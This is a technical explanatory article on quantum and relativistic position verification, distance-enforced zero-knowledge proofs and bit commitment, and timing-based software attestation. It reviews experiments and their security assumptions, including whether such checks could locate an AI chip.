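Fibre absorbs some photons and detectors miss others, so an honest prover sometimes has to answer that no photon arrived. Attackers can exploit this even without entanglement. The western attacker guesses the basis, measures the photon and tells its partner the guess and the result. Once both know the true basis, they report the result if the guess was right and otherwise claim that the photon was lost. They never give a wrong answer, and they appear to lose only half the photons. With two bases, the verifiers must therefore reject any prover that loses half or more. Even fibre with a very low loss of 0.142 decibels per kilometre absorbs half the photons within about 21 km.

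The verifiers can use more bases so that attackers guess correctly less often. But the share of photons that survive falls exponentially with distance, so the number of bases has to rise exponentially. Allerstorfer and colleagues proposed another method in 2025. Before the prover learns the basis, it has to say whether the photon arrived, so attackers can't claim that a photon was lost because they guessed the basis wrong. According to *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks* (Kon, Bigagli and colleagues, 2026), this method requires the prover to perform a difficult joint measurement on two photons.

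Slow photons are less of a problem. Bluhm and colleagues showed that the delay in ordinary fibre does not weaken the version in which the prover measures the qubit, because the verifiers can send the photon early. The photon is useless without the basis, so only the classical challenges and answers need to travel at nearly the speed of light. In the version where the prover returns the qubit, the qubit also has to arrive on time.

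Most protocols need many rounds because attackers have a fair chance of passing any single one. For the protocol that measures the qubit, that chance was proved to be at most 98%, so even with a prover that never makes a mistake, the verifiers would need almost 700 rounds to limit attackers' chance of passing them all to one in a million. *Quantum position verification in one shot* proved that the verifiers can instead send all the qubits in one round. The proof holds with errors in up to 3.6% of the qubits and with photons that travel slower than the full speed of light. Earlier one-round protocols required full-speed photons, and attackers could break them with one entangled pair per qubit, which is not enough to break the new protocol.

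### What a Bell test adds

The protocols above rely on the verifiers' quantum equipment working correctly. If a faulty source sometimes emits two identical photons, an attacker can keep one and forward the other, and the verifiers may never notice. A Bell test avoids this reliance by checking for entanglement using only the equipment's inputs and outputs.

The simplest version is a game named CHSH after its inventors. Two players who can't communicate each receive a random bit, a or b, and each answer with a bit, r or s. They win if

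r ⊕ s = a·b

so their answers must differ when both receive a 1 and must match otherwise. Players who always answer 0 win three times out of four, and no strategy agreed in advance does better. Players who measure an entangled pair, each choosing the measurement according to the bit received, can win about 85% of the time. A score reliably above 75% therefore shows that the players share entanglement, whoever built their devices. A test is "loophole-free" if the players are far enough apart that no signal at light speed could connect them during a round, and if it counts every round, including those in which a detector missed its photon.

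Correlations this strong also can't be shared freely. If the verifier's device and a second device beat the limit, a third device can't independently give the same answers as the second. Two attackers on opposite sides of P would need almost exactly this kind of agreement, because each must send its verifier the same answer on time, and that answer must have the right correlation with the verifier's own result.

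### The experiment at NIST

Kavuri and colleagues ran this kind of position check at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, using data from autumn 2024, and published a revised account in August 2026. The two verifiers were 195.1 metres apart, with the prover roughly in the middle. A source beside one verifier tried to produce an entangled pair of photons about 250,000 times a second. One photon went to the prover and the other stayed with the verifier. Each verifier also sent the prover a random bit, and the prover made one measurement if the two bits matched and another if they differed.

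In each trial, the researchers calculated a number from the verifier's and prover's results, using a rule under which attackers average at most 1. They then multiplied the numbers from all the trials. An attacker is like a gambler who bets everything on each game, when the games return, on average, no more than the stake. Such a gambler has at most a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of ending up with at least 2⁶⁴ times the starting money. The researchers accepted a run only if its product reached 2⁶⁴, so attackers of the kind they considered have at most about one chance in 18 quintillion of passing.

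Of the 335 runs, 326 passed. The analysis of 232 two-minute runs assumed that attackers shared no entanglement before a trial, and 224 of those runs passed. The analysis of the other 103 runs, which lasted four minutes each, allowed for a little entanglement, and 102 passed.

A successful run places the prover in a region 4.53 times smaller in volume than a classical protocol with the same delays could establish. The region is about 79 metres long, compared with 195 metres for even a perfect classical protocol. It does not have to include the verifiers.

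The weakness is that the researchers allowed the attackers very little entanglement. They measured it by its "robustness", which is 0 for particles that aren't entangled and 1 for a perfect entangled pair, and allowed an average of 8 × 10⁻⁶ per trial. Their own source produced a pair only about once in 350 attempts, yet had a robustness of 2 × 10⁻³ per trial, 250 times as much. They acknowledge that attackers who shared two pairs of qubits with that robustness could break the version they built. Attackers with two such sources might therefore succeed.

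The suggested remedy, which nobody has yet tried, is again to lengthen the challenges. With 229 bits from each verifier instead of one, and six times as many trials, attackers would need to share or send at least one three-level quantum particle per trial. With 999 bits from each verifier, attackers who had fewer than 8 qubits and exchanged only classical messages would need more than 120 quantum operations per trial. The function has a short formula, so the prover wouldn't need a giant table.

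The verifiers do not have to trust the photon source, which an attacker may even control, or the inner workings of the measuring devices. They still have to trust a good deal:

- They must know where their own laboratories are and keep intruders out.
- Their clocks, ordinary computers and records must be reliable.
- The random choices must be unpredictable and independent of each other in the ways the proof requires.
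- Shielding must stop the measuring station from leaking information. For the runs that assumed no shared entanglement, the photon meant for the prover must not leak to the far side of the target region.
- The attackers' entanglement must stay below the assumed limit, which the verifiers can't check.

Someone who jams or disturbs the signals can make an honest prover fail, but this doesn't help an attacker pass.

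### Other experiments

In 2025 Kanneworff and colleagues published an experiment with true single photons. Each verifier sends the prover one photon, and the prover tests whether the two are alike. Kon and colleagues describe the experiment as a partial implementation of a protocol that isn't secure against entangled attackers. The experiment was a useful test of the optical equipment, but it didn't verify a position.

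In *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States*, Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (2026) used weak laser pulses, which are much easier to make. The pulses contained 0.52 photons on average, so about 10% contained two or more, and an attacker could split those. The team assumed that attackers would always answer these pulses correctly, and set the passing score high enough that they would still almost certainly fail. All five trials passed. Each used 10 million pulses and took about five seconds, and attackers had at most one chance in two billion of passing.

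Fan-Yuan and colleagues used 40 challenge bits in total and stored a random function in a terabit of memory. Looking up an entry took 117 nanoseconds, almost half of the total delay of 248 nanoseconds, which corresponds to a position uncertainty of 74.3 metres. They calculate that attackers would need at least 10 million perfect entangled pairs per second, over a hundred times more than current equipment can distribute. This figure relies on the n/2 − 5 bound, so the caution about classical memory and communication applies here too. Attackers with good quantum memories could also collect the pairs slowly beforehand.

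Fan-Yuan and colleagues say their verifiers were 2 km apart and call the experiment a complete demonstration. Kavuri and colleagues disagree. They say the experiment simulated the distance with spools of fibre, and they claim the first complete demonstration for themselves. If the fibre was on spools, the experiment showed that the equipment is fast and accurate enough but did not locate a device 1 km away.

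In September 2026, Kon and colleagues, from the bank JPMorganChase and the company Qunnect, addressed photon loss by reversing the direction of the photons. The prover makes the entangled pairs, keeps one photon of each and sends the other to a verifier. If that photon is lost on the way, the trusted verifier ignores the round. Attackers gain nothing from this loss because nobody knows the basis yet. Only losses at the prover's end matter. With 16 bases, the prover has to detect more than about 6% of its photons, and their prover detected 20%.

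One experiment verified the position of a device about 60 metres away in 22 minutes, using only commercially available components. The allowed chance of false acceptance was 1%, far higher than in the other two experiments. The result also depends on the assumption that attackers use the same strategy independently in every round.

The proof relies on the random-oracle model, which treats a hash function as a perfectly random function that attackers can use only by submitting inputs and reading outputs. Under that assumption, nobody can learn the basis until both challenges are in the same place. But a real hash function is a published program, and attackers with enough entanglement could in principle run it jointly from two places. For a good hash function with long inputs, this would probably take far too many resources to be practical. The experiment, however, used four bits from each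 verifier and a table with only 256 entries, which an attacker could copy, so it is better evidence that the hardware works than that the system is secure.

### Verifiers without quantum equipment

Photon loss isn't a problem if the verifier sends and receives only classical messages. The classical impossibility theorem doesn't rule out such a protocol if the prover has a quantum device, because attackers can't copy the quantum state inside it. Liu, Liu and Qian described one in 2021. Its security assumes that a certain mathematical problem is too hard even for quantum computers, and the honest prover needs a large, error-corrected quantum computer. A later approach uses random quantum operations, but checking the results takes an exponential amount of classical computation.

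Kon, Kaleoglu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Classical Verifier Position Verification from Non-Local Games*, propose simpler equipment. Two devices inside a protected area such as a data centre share entangled pairs and play the CHSH game, with hashes of the verifiers' messages as the questions. Each device sends its answer to both verifiers. Attackers outside the area can achieve a high score or send matching answers to both verifiers, but not both reliably. If they win a share ω of the games, their answers must disagree in at least

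(8/9)·(ω − 3/4)²

of the rounds. At the highest possible quantum score, that is just under 1%, which the verifiers can detect over many rounds.

The positions of the devices matter as much as the entanglement. In a three-player game called GHZ, entangled players can win every time, but any two answers determine the third. Kon, Kaleoglu and Chakraborty show that when the devices and verifiers are arranged in two triangles, attackers can fake a missing device by working out its answer from the other two devices' answers. Asking all possible combinations of questions or moving the verifiers prevents this.

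This proof also uses the random-oracle model, and it assumes the devices answer instantly. The researchers leave a full treatment of processing delays to later work, and nobody has yet tested the protocol. It would let verifiers use existing networks, but their messages would still have to travel by a fast, direct route to locate a device within a small region.

### What a successful check certifies

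Kavuri and colleagues conclude that when a prover passes the test at NIST, something inside the target region performed a quantum operation that depended on the challenges. This holds only for attackers within the entanglement limit and only for the times of the trials. Since the prover has no secret, anyone who puts suitable optical equipment in the region can pass.

This makes the method a poor way to find a particular AI chip. Today's chips can't measure photons, so a separate quantum device would have to do it. The owner could leave that device in Singapore and ship the chip elsewhere, and every check would still pass.

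Buhrman and colleagues describe a protocol that links a message to a place. A device sends a 1 by answering the position check correctly and a 0 by sometimes withholding the answer. If the message is suitably encoded, attackers who share no entanglement can't alter it. The verifiers learn that the message came from the base, for example, but not which machine there sent it.

The verifiers could tie the test to a particular chip by making the measurement depend on its device key, so that the quantum device cannot measure until the chip has finished its calculation. But as long as the key stays in the chip, ordinary distance bounds from several verifiers are enough to check its position, so the quantum part would matter only if somebody copied the key. The thief would still have to put a quantum device at the claimed position, but could leave the chip anywhere.

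## Can distance guarantee that two parties are not communicating?

Distance can stop two provers from conferring, as in the Geneva experiment, but only for the time light takes to travel between them, which is d/c for a separation d.

| Separation | Longest enforced silence |
|---|---|
| 30 metres | 100 nanoseconds |
| 1 km | 3.3 microseconds |
| 131 km (Geneva to Bern) | 437 microseconds |
| The Earth's diameter | about 42 milliseconds |
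| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds |

People take roughly a fifth of a second to react, so distance alone could not isolate two human suspects, however far apart they were on Earth. Distance can isolate electronic devices, which answer simple questions in well under a microsecond.

The parties can communicate between windows of silence, so a thousand one-microsecond windows don't add up to a millisecond of continuous isolation. Protocols therefore use many short rounds, each with new, unpredictable questions.

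Preventing communication also doesn't prevent coordination, since the parties can still use a plan or entanglement they shared beforehand. But no plan can make one party's answer depend on a question that only the other has just received. All the methods below rely on this restriction.

### Why question two provers?

A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. It is three-colourable if you can give each vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Nobody knows an efficient method that always finds such a colouring for large graphs, but anyone can quickly check one. The problem is also "NP-complete", which means that every puzzle whose solution is quick to check can be translated into a three-colouring problem.

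In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a claim is true, such as that a graph is three-colourable, without revealing anything else. The prover must first seal the colour of each vertex in an envelope. The verifier then picks an edge and asks for the colours of its two ends. If the colours weren't sealed first, a prover without a valid colouring could answer "red and blue" every time. Digital envelopes exist, but with a single prover their security depends on some mathematical problem being too hard to solve.

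In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) removed this dependence by adding a second prover. They imagined a bank customer with two cards and a cash machine that stops the cards from communicating once they are inside. They proved that every problem of this type has a two-prover zero-knowledge proof that doesn't rely on a hard mathematical problem. If the provers do manage to communicate, the verifier may believe something false, but the secret stays safe.

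*Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* simplified the method enough to make it practical. *On the Relativistic Zero Knowledge Quantum Proofs of Knowledge* (2024) sets out a version with these steps:

1. The provers agree on a colouring with the colours 0, 1 and 2, and shuffle the colours at random for each round. They split each vertex's colour into two random labels that add up to it. (If the sum is 3 or more, they subtract 3.)
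2. Each verifier sends its prover an edge and a bit. The bit says which of the two labels the prover must return for each end of the edge.
3. In some rounds, both provers receive the same edge but opposite bits. The verifiers add the labels to get the two colours, which must differ.
4. In the other rounds, both provers receive the same bit, with edges that share at least one vertex. Their labels for any shared vertex must match.

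For example, suppose one end of an edge has colour 1, split into labels 2 and 2, and the other has colour 2, split into 0 and 2. One prover answers "2, 0" and the other "2, 2". The verifiers add the two labels for each end, get 1 and 2, and accept. They learn only that the two ends have different colours, since the shuffling makes the colours random.

A prover can't tell from its own question whether the verifiers are comparing colours or checking for consistency. To pass the consistency checks every time, two provers without entanglement must answer from one fixed set of labels. These labels define a colouring, and if the graph isn't three-colourable, at least one edge has the same colour at both ends. The graph has 1,097 edges and the verifiers compare colours in one round in five, so they test that edge about once in 5,485 rounds. After about 550,000 rounds, the provers' chance of never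 being caught is at most e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

### Committing to a bit

Distance can also secure a bit commitment, which serves the same purpose as a sealed envelope. Alice chooses 0 or 1 and reveals her choice later. Bob must learn nothing about the bit before she reveals it (hiding), and she must be unable to change it (binding). Two people who don't trust each other could use this to toss a coin by telephone: Alice commits to a bit, Bob guesses it aloud, and Alice reveals it. Sealed-bid auctions and secure voting also use commitments.

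One Alice and one Bob can't make a bit commitment perfectly secure by exchanging ordinary messages. If the messages Bob has fit a 0 and a 1 equally well, an Alice with unlimited computing power can work out how to open the commitment as either.

Quantum messages don't help, as Mayers and, independently, Lo and Chau proved in the 1990s. Let |ψ₀⟩ be the quantum state that Alice and Bob share after an honest commitment to 0, and |ψ₁⟩ the state after a commitment to 1. Perfect hiding means that Bob's part looks the same in both cases. Quantum theory then guarantees an operation U on Alice's part alone such that

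|ψ₁⟩ = (U ⊗ 1)|ψ₀⟩

Alice can therefore commit to 0 and apply U just before opening if she would rather reveal 1. She has to postpone her measurements and keep her random choices in quantum form, which *Statistically-Secure Bit Commitment and Coin Flipping Protocols Based on Quantum Hardware Assumptions* (2026) calls "purification and delayed measurement". A weaker form of the attack works if the hiding is only nearly perfect. Broadbent and Schaffner (2015), in *Quantum Cryptography Beyond Quantum Key Distribution*, treat the result as a warning to cryptographers who hope for a quantum advantage.

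These theorems assume that Alice acts in one place. Ben-Or and colleagues had already used one prover to commit to a bit and another to reveal it, but Bob had no reliable way to check that the two were isolated. *Unconditionally Secure Bit Commitment* (Kent, 1999) relies on distance instead of walls to isolate them. Alice and Bob each have an agent at both of two distant sites. Kent suggests that the agents could be governments and embassies, with Andorra's government and Belize's embassy at one site, and Belize's government and Andorra's embassy at the other. Neither side has to trust the other's claims about its location, because each agent must answer test signals quickly enough to show that it is near the agreed site.

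### The algebra of a two-site commitment

Lunghi, Kaniewski and colleagues (2014), in *Practical relativistic bit commitment*, analysed a particularly simple scheme. Alice's agents share a secret random string a of n bits. To commit to a bit b, they do the following:

1. At the first site, Bob's agent sends a random n-bit string x. Alice's agent replies with y = a if b is 0, or y = a ⊕ x if b is 1. (The symbol ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ.)
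2. To open the commitment, Alice's first agent announces b, and her second agent sends a to Bob's agent at the other site, before light could have brought x there.
3. Bob's agents bring their data together and check that y ⊕ a is all zeros if b is 0, or equals x if b is 1.

Suppose a is 0110 and x is 1011. Alice's agent replies 0110 to commit to 0, or 1101 to commit to 1. Bob sees a random string either way, so the bit is perfectly hidden.

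If the reply was 0110, Alice's second agent can open a 0 by sending 0110. To open a 1, she would have to send 0110 ⊕ 1011 = 1101, but she doesn't know that x is 1011. With four bits, she guesses correctly one time in 16. The operation U that breaks ordinary quantum commitments doesn't help her, because it depends on x, which only her partner has seen.

Let p₀ be the probability that Alice could successfully open a 0 if someone demanded it just after the commitment, and p₁ the same for a 1. An honest Alice has p₀ + p₁ = 1, and one who could always open either bit would have 2. Lunghi and colleagues give these limits:

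p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1 + 2⁻ⁿ for agents without entanglement

p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1 + √2 · 2⁻ⁿᐟ² for agents with any amount of entanglement

Entanglement helps because the second agent could have one measurement that reveals the string for opening a 0 and another that reveals the string for opening a 1, without being able to perform both. With one-bit strings, cheating amounts to playing the CHSH game from the previous section, and the sum is twice the chance of winning, or 1.5 without entanglement and about 1.71 with it. The advantage shrinks quickly as the strings get longer, and with 512 bits the sum exceeds 1 by at most about 10⁻⁷⁷.

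This is still a weak kind of binding. If there were three options instead of two, Alice could satisfy the limit by being able to open each with probability 1/3, without having committed to any of them. A commitment that is safe by itself may therefore fail inside a larger protocol, and *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024) recommends checking each combination separately.

### Making a commitment last

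The two-site commitment expires once light has had time to carry x to the second site, because Alice's agent there could then open the commitment as either bit. Light takes 437 microseconds to travel between Geneva and Bern.

Kent (2011) proposed another scheme in *Unconditionally Secure Bit Commitment by Transmitting Measurement Outcomes*. Bob gives Alice a series of photons whose polarisations only he knows. To commit to 0, she measures them all in the upright basis, and to commit to 1, she measures them all in the diagonal basis. She sends the results to her agents at two distant sites, who both hand them to Bob's agents at the moment of opening. Bob checks that the two lists match each other and fit the photons he sent. Since the result of each measurement has to reach both sites, Alice must have measured the photons at least d/2c before the opening, where d is the distance between the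 sites.

*Experimental bit commitment based on quantum communication and special relativity* (2013) reports fifty commitments to each bit, using sites in Geneva and Singapore. The sites are 9,354 km apart in a straight line through the Earth, which allows a commitment to last 15.6 milliseconds. Even with sites at opposite ends of the Earth, a commitment of this kind lasts only about 21 milliseconds. *Experimental unconditionally secure bit commitment* (2013) reports eight runs, with about 1% of the bits wrong when the bases matched.

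Timing doesn't always reveal a single place or moment at which Alice decided. *Quantum Tasks in Minkowski Space* (2012) points out that her agents might make the commitment through coordinated actions at several places. A definition of security has to specify whether that counts as cheating.

Alice's agents can extend a commitment by taking turns. Before x can reach the second site, Bob's agent there makes Alice's agent commit to the secret string a. That new commitment uses another secret string, her first agent then commits to that string, and so on. In Kent's 1999 scheme, the amount of data grew exponentially with the number of rounds. He estimated that about 10 rounds, or roughly one second, were practical with 100-gigabaud links and sites a tenth of a light-second apart. *Secure Classical Bit Commitment using Fixed Capacity Communication Channels* describes a later scheme that can continue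 indefinitely at a constant data rate.

Lunghi and colleagues found a simpler version. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the strings from Bob's agents, and a₁, a₂ and so on are Alice's secrets, her replies are

y₁ = a₁ ⊕ b·x₁

yₖ = aₖ ⊕ (xₖ ∗ aₖ₋₁) for every later round before the opening

where ∗ is a form of multiplication for n-bit strings that Bob can reverse if he knows xₖ (and xₖ isn't all zeros). To open the commitment, Alice reveals b and her last secret. Bob then works backwards from each secret to the one before it until he reaches a₁ and can check the bit.

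A test of this between Geneva and Bern used 512-bit strings. Six rounds, 400 microseconds apart, kept a commitment going for 2 milliseconds, and the limit on p₀ + p₁ was 1 + 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The proof allowed few further rounds, because each added round increases the excess over 1 to roughly its square root. One more round would have raised it to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and a second to about 4 × 10⁻³.

Chakraborty, Chailloux and Leverrier, and independently Fehr and Fillinger, soon proved a tighter bound, in which the excess grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. In *24-Hour Relativistic Bit Commitment*, Verbanis, Martin and colleagues (2016) used this result to keep a commitment going for a day between two sites 7 km apart in and around Geneva. This took five billion rounds with 128-bit strings and 162 gigabytes of data, and the excess was at most 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. An ordinary computer then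 needed 72 hours to check the opening, though they estimated dedicated hardware could do it in about 90 minutes.

A longer distance makes the work easier because it requires fewer rounds. By their calculation, a one-year commitment would take 59 terabytes over 7 km but only 81 gigabytes over 10,000 km. The proofs for all these many-round commitments cover only agents who share no entanglement.

### Proofs about graphs in practice

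In the Geneva experiment described earlier, Alikhani and colleagues ran the three-colouring protocol with two provers 390 metres apart, and then 60 metres apart. The graph had 588 vertices and 1,097 edges. Half a million rounds took about two seconds at the longer distance and one second at the shorter. The provers could compute an answer in 8 nanoseconds, and most of the delay came from the optical links. Alikhani and colleagues think better hardware could allow the sites to be within about a metre of each other.

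Ma, Kon and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum-Safe Identity Verification using Relativistic Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, reduced the necessary distance to 30 metres. They ran the protocol between two places 40 metres apart in a JPMorganChase building in Singapore. The questions and answers for 600,000 rounds took 0.04 seconds, and the whole process, including preparation and checking, took 1.4 seconds.

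The security proof for both experiments assumes that the provers share no entanglement. In some colouring games, entangled provers can always convince a verifier that a graph needs fewer colours than it does. Ma and colleagues argue that this isn't an urgent problem for bank cards, because a card can't yet store entangled particles for long. They also looked for a protocol that would stay secure once cards can do this.

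One option is to add a third prover, who receives the same question as one of the other two and must give the same answer. This uses the limit on sharing quantum correlations from the previous section. Ma and colleagues built the three-prover version and ran up to six million rounds, but the existing proof requires about 2 × 10¹⁸, which would take their equipment more than 200,000 years. A tighter analysis reduces this to about 1,700 years. Their experiment shows that the hardware works, but it falls far short of the security that the third prover is supposed to provide.

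They also proved that a modified two-prover protocol is secure against entangled provers, but the proof guarantees only about a 1/m⁸ chance of catching a cheat in each round, where m is the number of edges. For a thousand edges, that is about once in 10²⁴ rounds.

*Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient approach that uses two-site commitments as the envelopes. In each round, one prover commits to the colours of all the vertices, and the other opens the commitments for the two vertices at the ends of a randomly chosen edge. The verifiers can then check consistency and colour in the same round. Even if entangled provers can hide a badly coloured edge about half the time, 220,000 rounds are enough for an error of e⁻¹⁰⁰. In an experiment between two buildings 300 metres apart at Nanjing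 University, the rounds took 0.22 seconds in total.

| Experiment | Distance between provers | Rounds for an error of e⁻¹⁰⁰ | Time at the tested speed | Security claimed against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alikhani and colleagues | 390 m and 60 m | about 550,000 | 2 s and 1 s | Provers without entanglement |
| Ma and colleagues, two provers | 40 m | about 600,000 | 0.04 s | Provers without entanglement |
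| Ma and colleagues, three provers | 52 m | about 2 × 10¹⁸ | over 200,000 years | Entangled provers |
| Weng and colleagues | 300 m | about 220,000 | 0.22 s | Entangled provers |

The small number of rounds in the last row is less certain than it appears in the table, because the proof behind it doesn't cover every way of cheating. The proof, by Weng and colleagues, assumes that dishonest provers start each round with an ordinary colouring, which must contain at least one mistake, and calculates how often they can hide the mistake. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that entangled provers might use a strategy that no fixed colouring describes, but reply that a solution to this kind of puzzle is by definition an ordinary list of colours. That definition doesn't restrict dishonest provers, who don't have to start from a list.

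Relativity might permit stronger links than entanglement. *Jamming Extensions of Quantum Correlations Lead to Hidden Superluminal Signaling* (2026) considers "jamming", a hypothetical effect in which one party changes how two other parties' results are correlated without changing what either of them sees alone. Someone can notice the change only by bringing both results together, so jamming needn't carry a message faster than light. Provers who could jam would almost always be able to open a certain three-prover commitment as whichever bit they chose. Nobody has observed jamming, and the hidden faster-than-light signaling named in the paper's title is a reason to doubt that it could exist alongside quantum theory.

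### Could this replace a PIN?

Alikhani and colleagues imagine a cash machine with two ports. Customers would spread their arms to insert a chip into each port, so they would never have to tell the machine a secret. In the design by Ma and colleagues, the bank gives each customer a graph as a public identity and stores its colouring on the customer's card. The card and the bank's own computer are the two provers.

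Weng and colleagues consider such uses premature. To identify a customer, the machine needs evidence that the card holds the colouring. The proofs show only that a colouring exists, which everybody already knows because the bank made the graph from one. Showing that the card holds it requires a stronger kind of proof, called a proof of knowledge. Weng and colleagues say that neither their own protocol nor the earlier relativistic ones have yet been shown to provide this.

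Identification also requires the assumption that the second prover made unnecessary. An impostor who can work out a colouring from the public graph can pass as the customer, so the graph has to be hard to colour, and not every large graph is. Alikhani and colleagues adapted a method known to produce very hard examples. Weng and colleagues used an algorithm from a 1988 paper by Turner, which mainly showed that almost all graphs of this type are easy to colour. That choice doesn't affect their timing results, but a bank would need to choose its graphs more carefully.

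### Where the provers are, and who else is there

Let the first verifier send its question at t₁ and receive the answer at t₂, and the second verifier send its question at t₃ and receive the answer at t₄. If the verifiers are a distance d apart, both answers are independent of the other question when

t₄ < t₁ + d/c and t₂ < t₃ + d/c

These conditions depend only on the verifiers' positions and clock readings, so the provers in the earlier Geneva example gained nothing by sitting side by side. A hidden helper beside a verifier can answer for the prover, but it can't learn the other verifier's question in time either.

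The provers' positions do matter if a verifier subtracts time for a slow connection. Suppose the verifiers are 300 km apart, so the window is one millisecond, and an honest prover is connected to its verifier by 100 km of ordinary fibre. The signal takes almost a millisecond to go there and back, so the verifier subtracts that from the response time. A helper hidden next to the verifier can then wait a full millisecond for news of the other question and still appear to answer on time. A verifier who makes this allowance has to know that the prover is at the stated place and that nobody closer can answer instead.

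Weng and colleagues say this is an obstacle to using their method on large fibre networks, where a prover might claim to be near one verifier while it is actually next to the other prover. They suggest first checking its position with a quantum protocol, but that check would depend on the limits on entanglement described in the previous section. Putting a verifier near each prover and subtracting nothing is simpler. Verbanis and colleagues required answers within 3 microseconds, so Alice's agents had to be within 450 metres of Bob's. For sites 10,000 km apart, they calculated that Bob could allow 20 milliseconds, so Alice's agents could be up to 3,000 km from his.

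The three-prover experiment by Ma and colleagues depends much more on knowing who is nearby. It used a single verifier in the middle, connected to each prover by 30 metres of fibre. Anyone who tapped the fibres next to the verifier would see all three questions at once, and the 52 metres between the provers would then guarantee nothing, so Ma and colleagues have to assume that nobody can intercept these messages.

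The verifiers' clocks must also agree. In the Nanjing experiment, the longest measured interval was 880 nanoseconds. Clock errors could have added 60 nanoseconds, leaving 60 before the limit of 1,000. To protect against fake GPS signals, Verbanis and colleagues suggest synchronising the clocks beforehand by carrying a third clock between the sites. With a margin of one millisecond, a day-long commitment then needs clocks accurate to about one part in 100 million.

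Finally, the provers must not know the questions in advance. The verifiers in the two-prover experiment by Ma and colleagues derived their edges from a common seed, using a generator based on the AES cipher. If the provers obtained the seed or could predict the generator's output, they would know both questions before the round and could prepare matching answers without communicating. Weng and colleagues used a quantum source of random numbers instead, so their questions don't depend on a cipher. But they stored the numbers before the experiment, and an intruder could have copied them.

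## Can timing show that a machine has no outside help or contact?

Calling a machine isolated can mean that it answered a question without another computer's help, or that nothing passes between it and the outside world. A timed challenge can show that no distant computer helped the machine while it was answering, but it cannot rule out all contact, because the machine could still exchange messages too slow to help it answer in time.

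Suppose a verifier asks a machine one unpredictable question every second and always gets the right answer within a microsecond. No computer more than 150 metres from the verifier can have seen the question and contributed to the answer. But the machine can send data abroad or receive instructions during the other 999,999 microseconds of every second. It can even send data while it is answering, because it doesn't have to wait for a reply.

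### How far away can a helper be?

Suppose the verifier is next to the machine and sets a deadline Δ for the answer. Let T be the shortest time in which any computer could work out the answer. The slack is then Δ − T. A machine that consults a helper at distance D has to send the question and wait for a reply, which takes at least 2D/c. The helper can therefore contribute only if

2D/c ≤ Δ − T

so it can be no farther away than c(Δ − T)/2. One microsecond of slack admits helpers within 150 metres, and one millisecond admits helpers within 150 km.

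T has to be the time the calculation would take on the fastest computer an adversary might use. If it takes one second on the tested machine and half a second on a newer one, the newer machine could be 75,000 km away, because half a second is left for messages to travel there and back. The rule also assumes that neither machine works while messages travel. If the tested machine can split the task with a helper and both can work at the same time, a cautious verifier sets T to zero and counts the whole deadline as slack.

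Processors don't always take the same time for the same task, so a verifier must allow for this variation to avoid rejecting honest machines. The sizes in this table are rough but typical.

| Source of variation | Size | Farthest helper it admits |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a value from main memory instead of the processor's own cache | 100 nanoseconds | 15 m |
| Starting a small program on a GPU | 10 microseconds | 1.5 km |
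| The operating system interrupting a program | 1 millisecond | 150 km |
| A clock that runs 1% fast or slow during a one-second calculation | 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km |

GPUs routinely change their clock speed by more than 1% as their temperature and power supply vary. Averaging many runs could reveal the regular delay that a helper adds, but only if the owner can't speed up the machine to compensate. Timing very short questions rules out helpers much better than timing long calculations.

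### Checking software against the clock

Software attestation uses timing to check what program a machine is running, without a device key or a security chip. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, by Perito and Tsudik, reviews schemes of this kind, including SWATT, an early method for small devices. The verifier sends a random seed, which determines the order in which the device reads its memory to compute a checksum. The verifier knows what the memory should contain, so it can compute the same checksum. Malware that has overwritten part of the memory can keep a copy of the original contents elsewhere and redirect some reads to it, but this slows the calculation.

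In *Pioneer* (2005), Seshadri, Luk and colleagues applied the idea to a PC processor, the Intel Pentium IV Xeon. Their program computes a checksum of its own instructions. If the right checksum arrives in time, the verifier concludes that the program is unmodified. The program then checks and starts whatever other software the verifier wants to run. The researchers used this method to build a detector for rootkits, malware that hides inside the operating system, and it found every publicly known rootkit for the version of Linux they tested.

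The verifier's conclusion depends on many assumptions. The verifier must know the machine's processor model, clock speed and memory speed, and it must be true that nobody has overclocked the processor or replaced it with a faster one. There must also be no quicker way to compute the checksum, since malware could use the time saved to hide its changes. Seshadri and colleagues chose simple instructions that are hard to speed up, but they had no proof that their program was the fastest possible.

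The machine must also have no outside help. Malware could pass the challenge to a faster computer that holds a clean copy of the program, which Seshadri and colleagues call a "proxy attack". They assume this doesn't happen, and suggest ensuring it by connecting the machine directly to the verifier with a cable and leaving it no other connection, or by configuring the local network so that the machine can send messages only to the verifier. The verifier must therefore isolate the machine before the timing can show anything about its software.

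A tighter deadline can't easily remove that requirement, because the checksum has to run long enough for the malware's delay to be noticeable. If malware slows the calculation by 1% and the network adds up to a millisecond of random delay, the checksum must take more than 100 milliseconds for the slowdown to show. A helper twice as fast needs only 50 milliseconds, which leaves enough time for a signal to reach it from 7,500 km away and return at the speed of light.

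Researchers later found other ways to cheat, such as compressing the legitimate program to make room for malware. Others designed a similar method with a formal proof. But a second device could still compute the answer and return it in time, as *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) points out.

### Leaving no room for malware

In 2010 Perito and Tsudik proposed erasing everything on a device instead of looking for malware. Their simplest protocol has four steps:

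1. The verifier sends as many random bits as the device's writable memory can hold, and the device stores them.
2. Once all the bits have arrived, the device sends them back.
3. The verifier sends the new software.
4. The device confirms that it has received it.

Random data can't be compressed, so malware that occupies y bits of memory leaves no room for y bits of the data. The device has to guess those bits, so its chance of returning the right data is at most 2⁻ʸ. For malware 8 bytes long, that chance is less than one in 18 quintillion.

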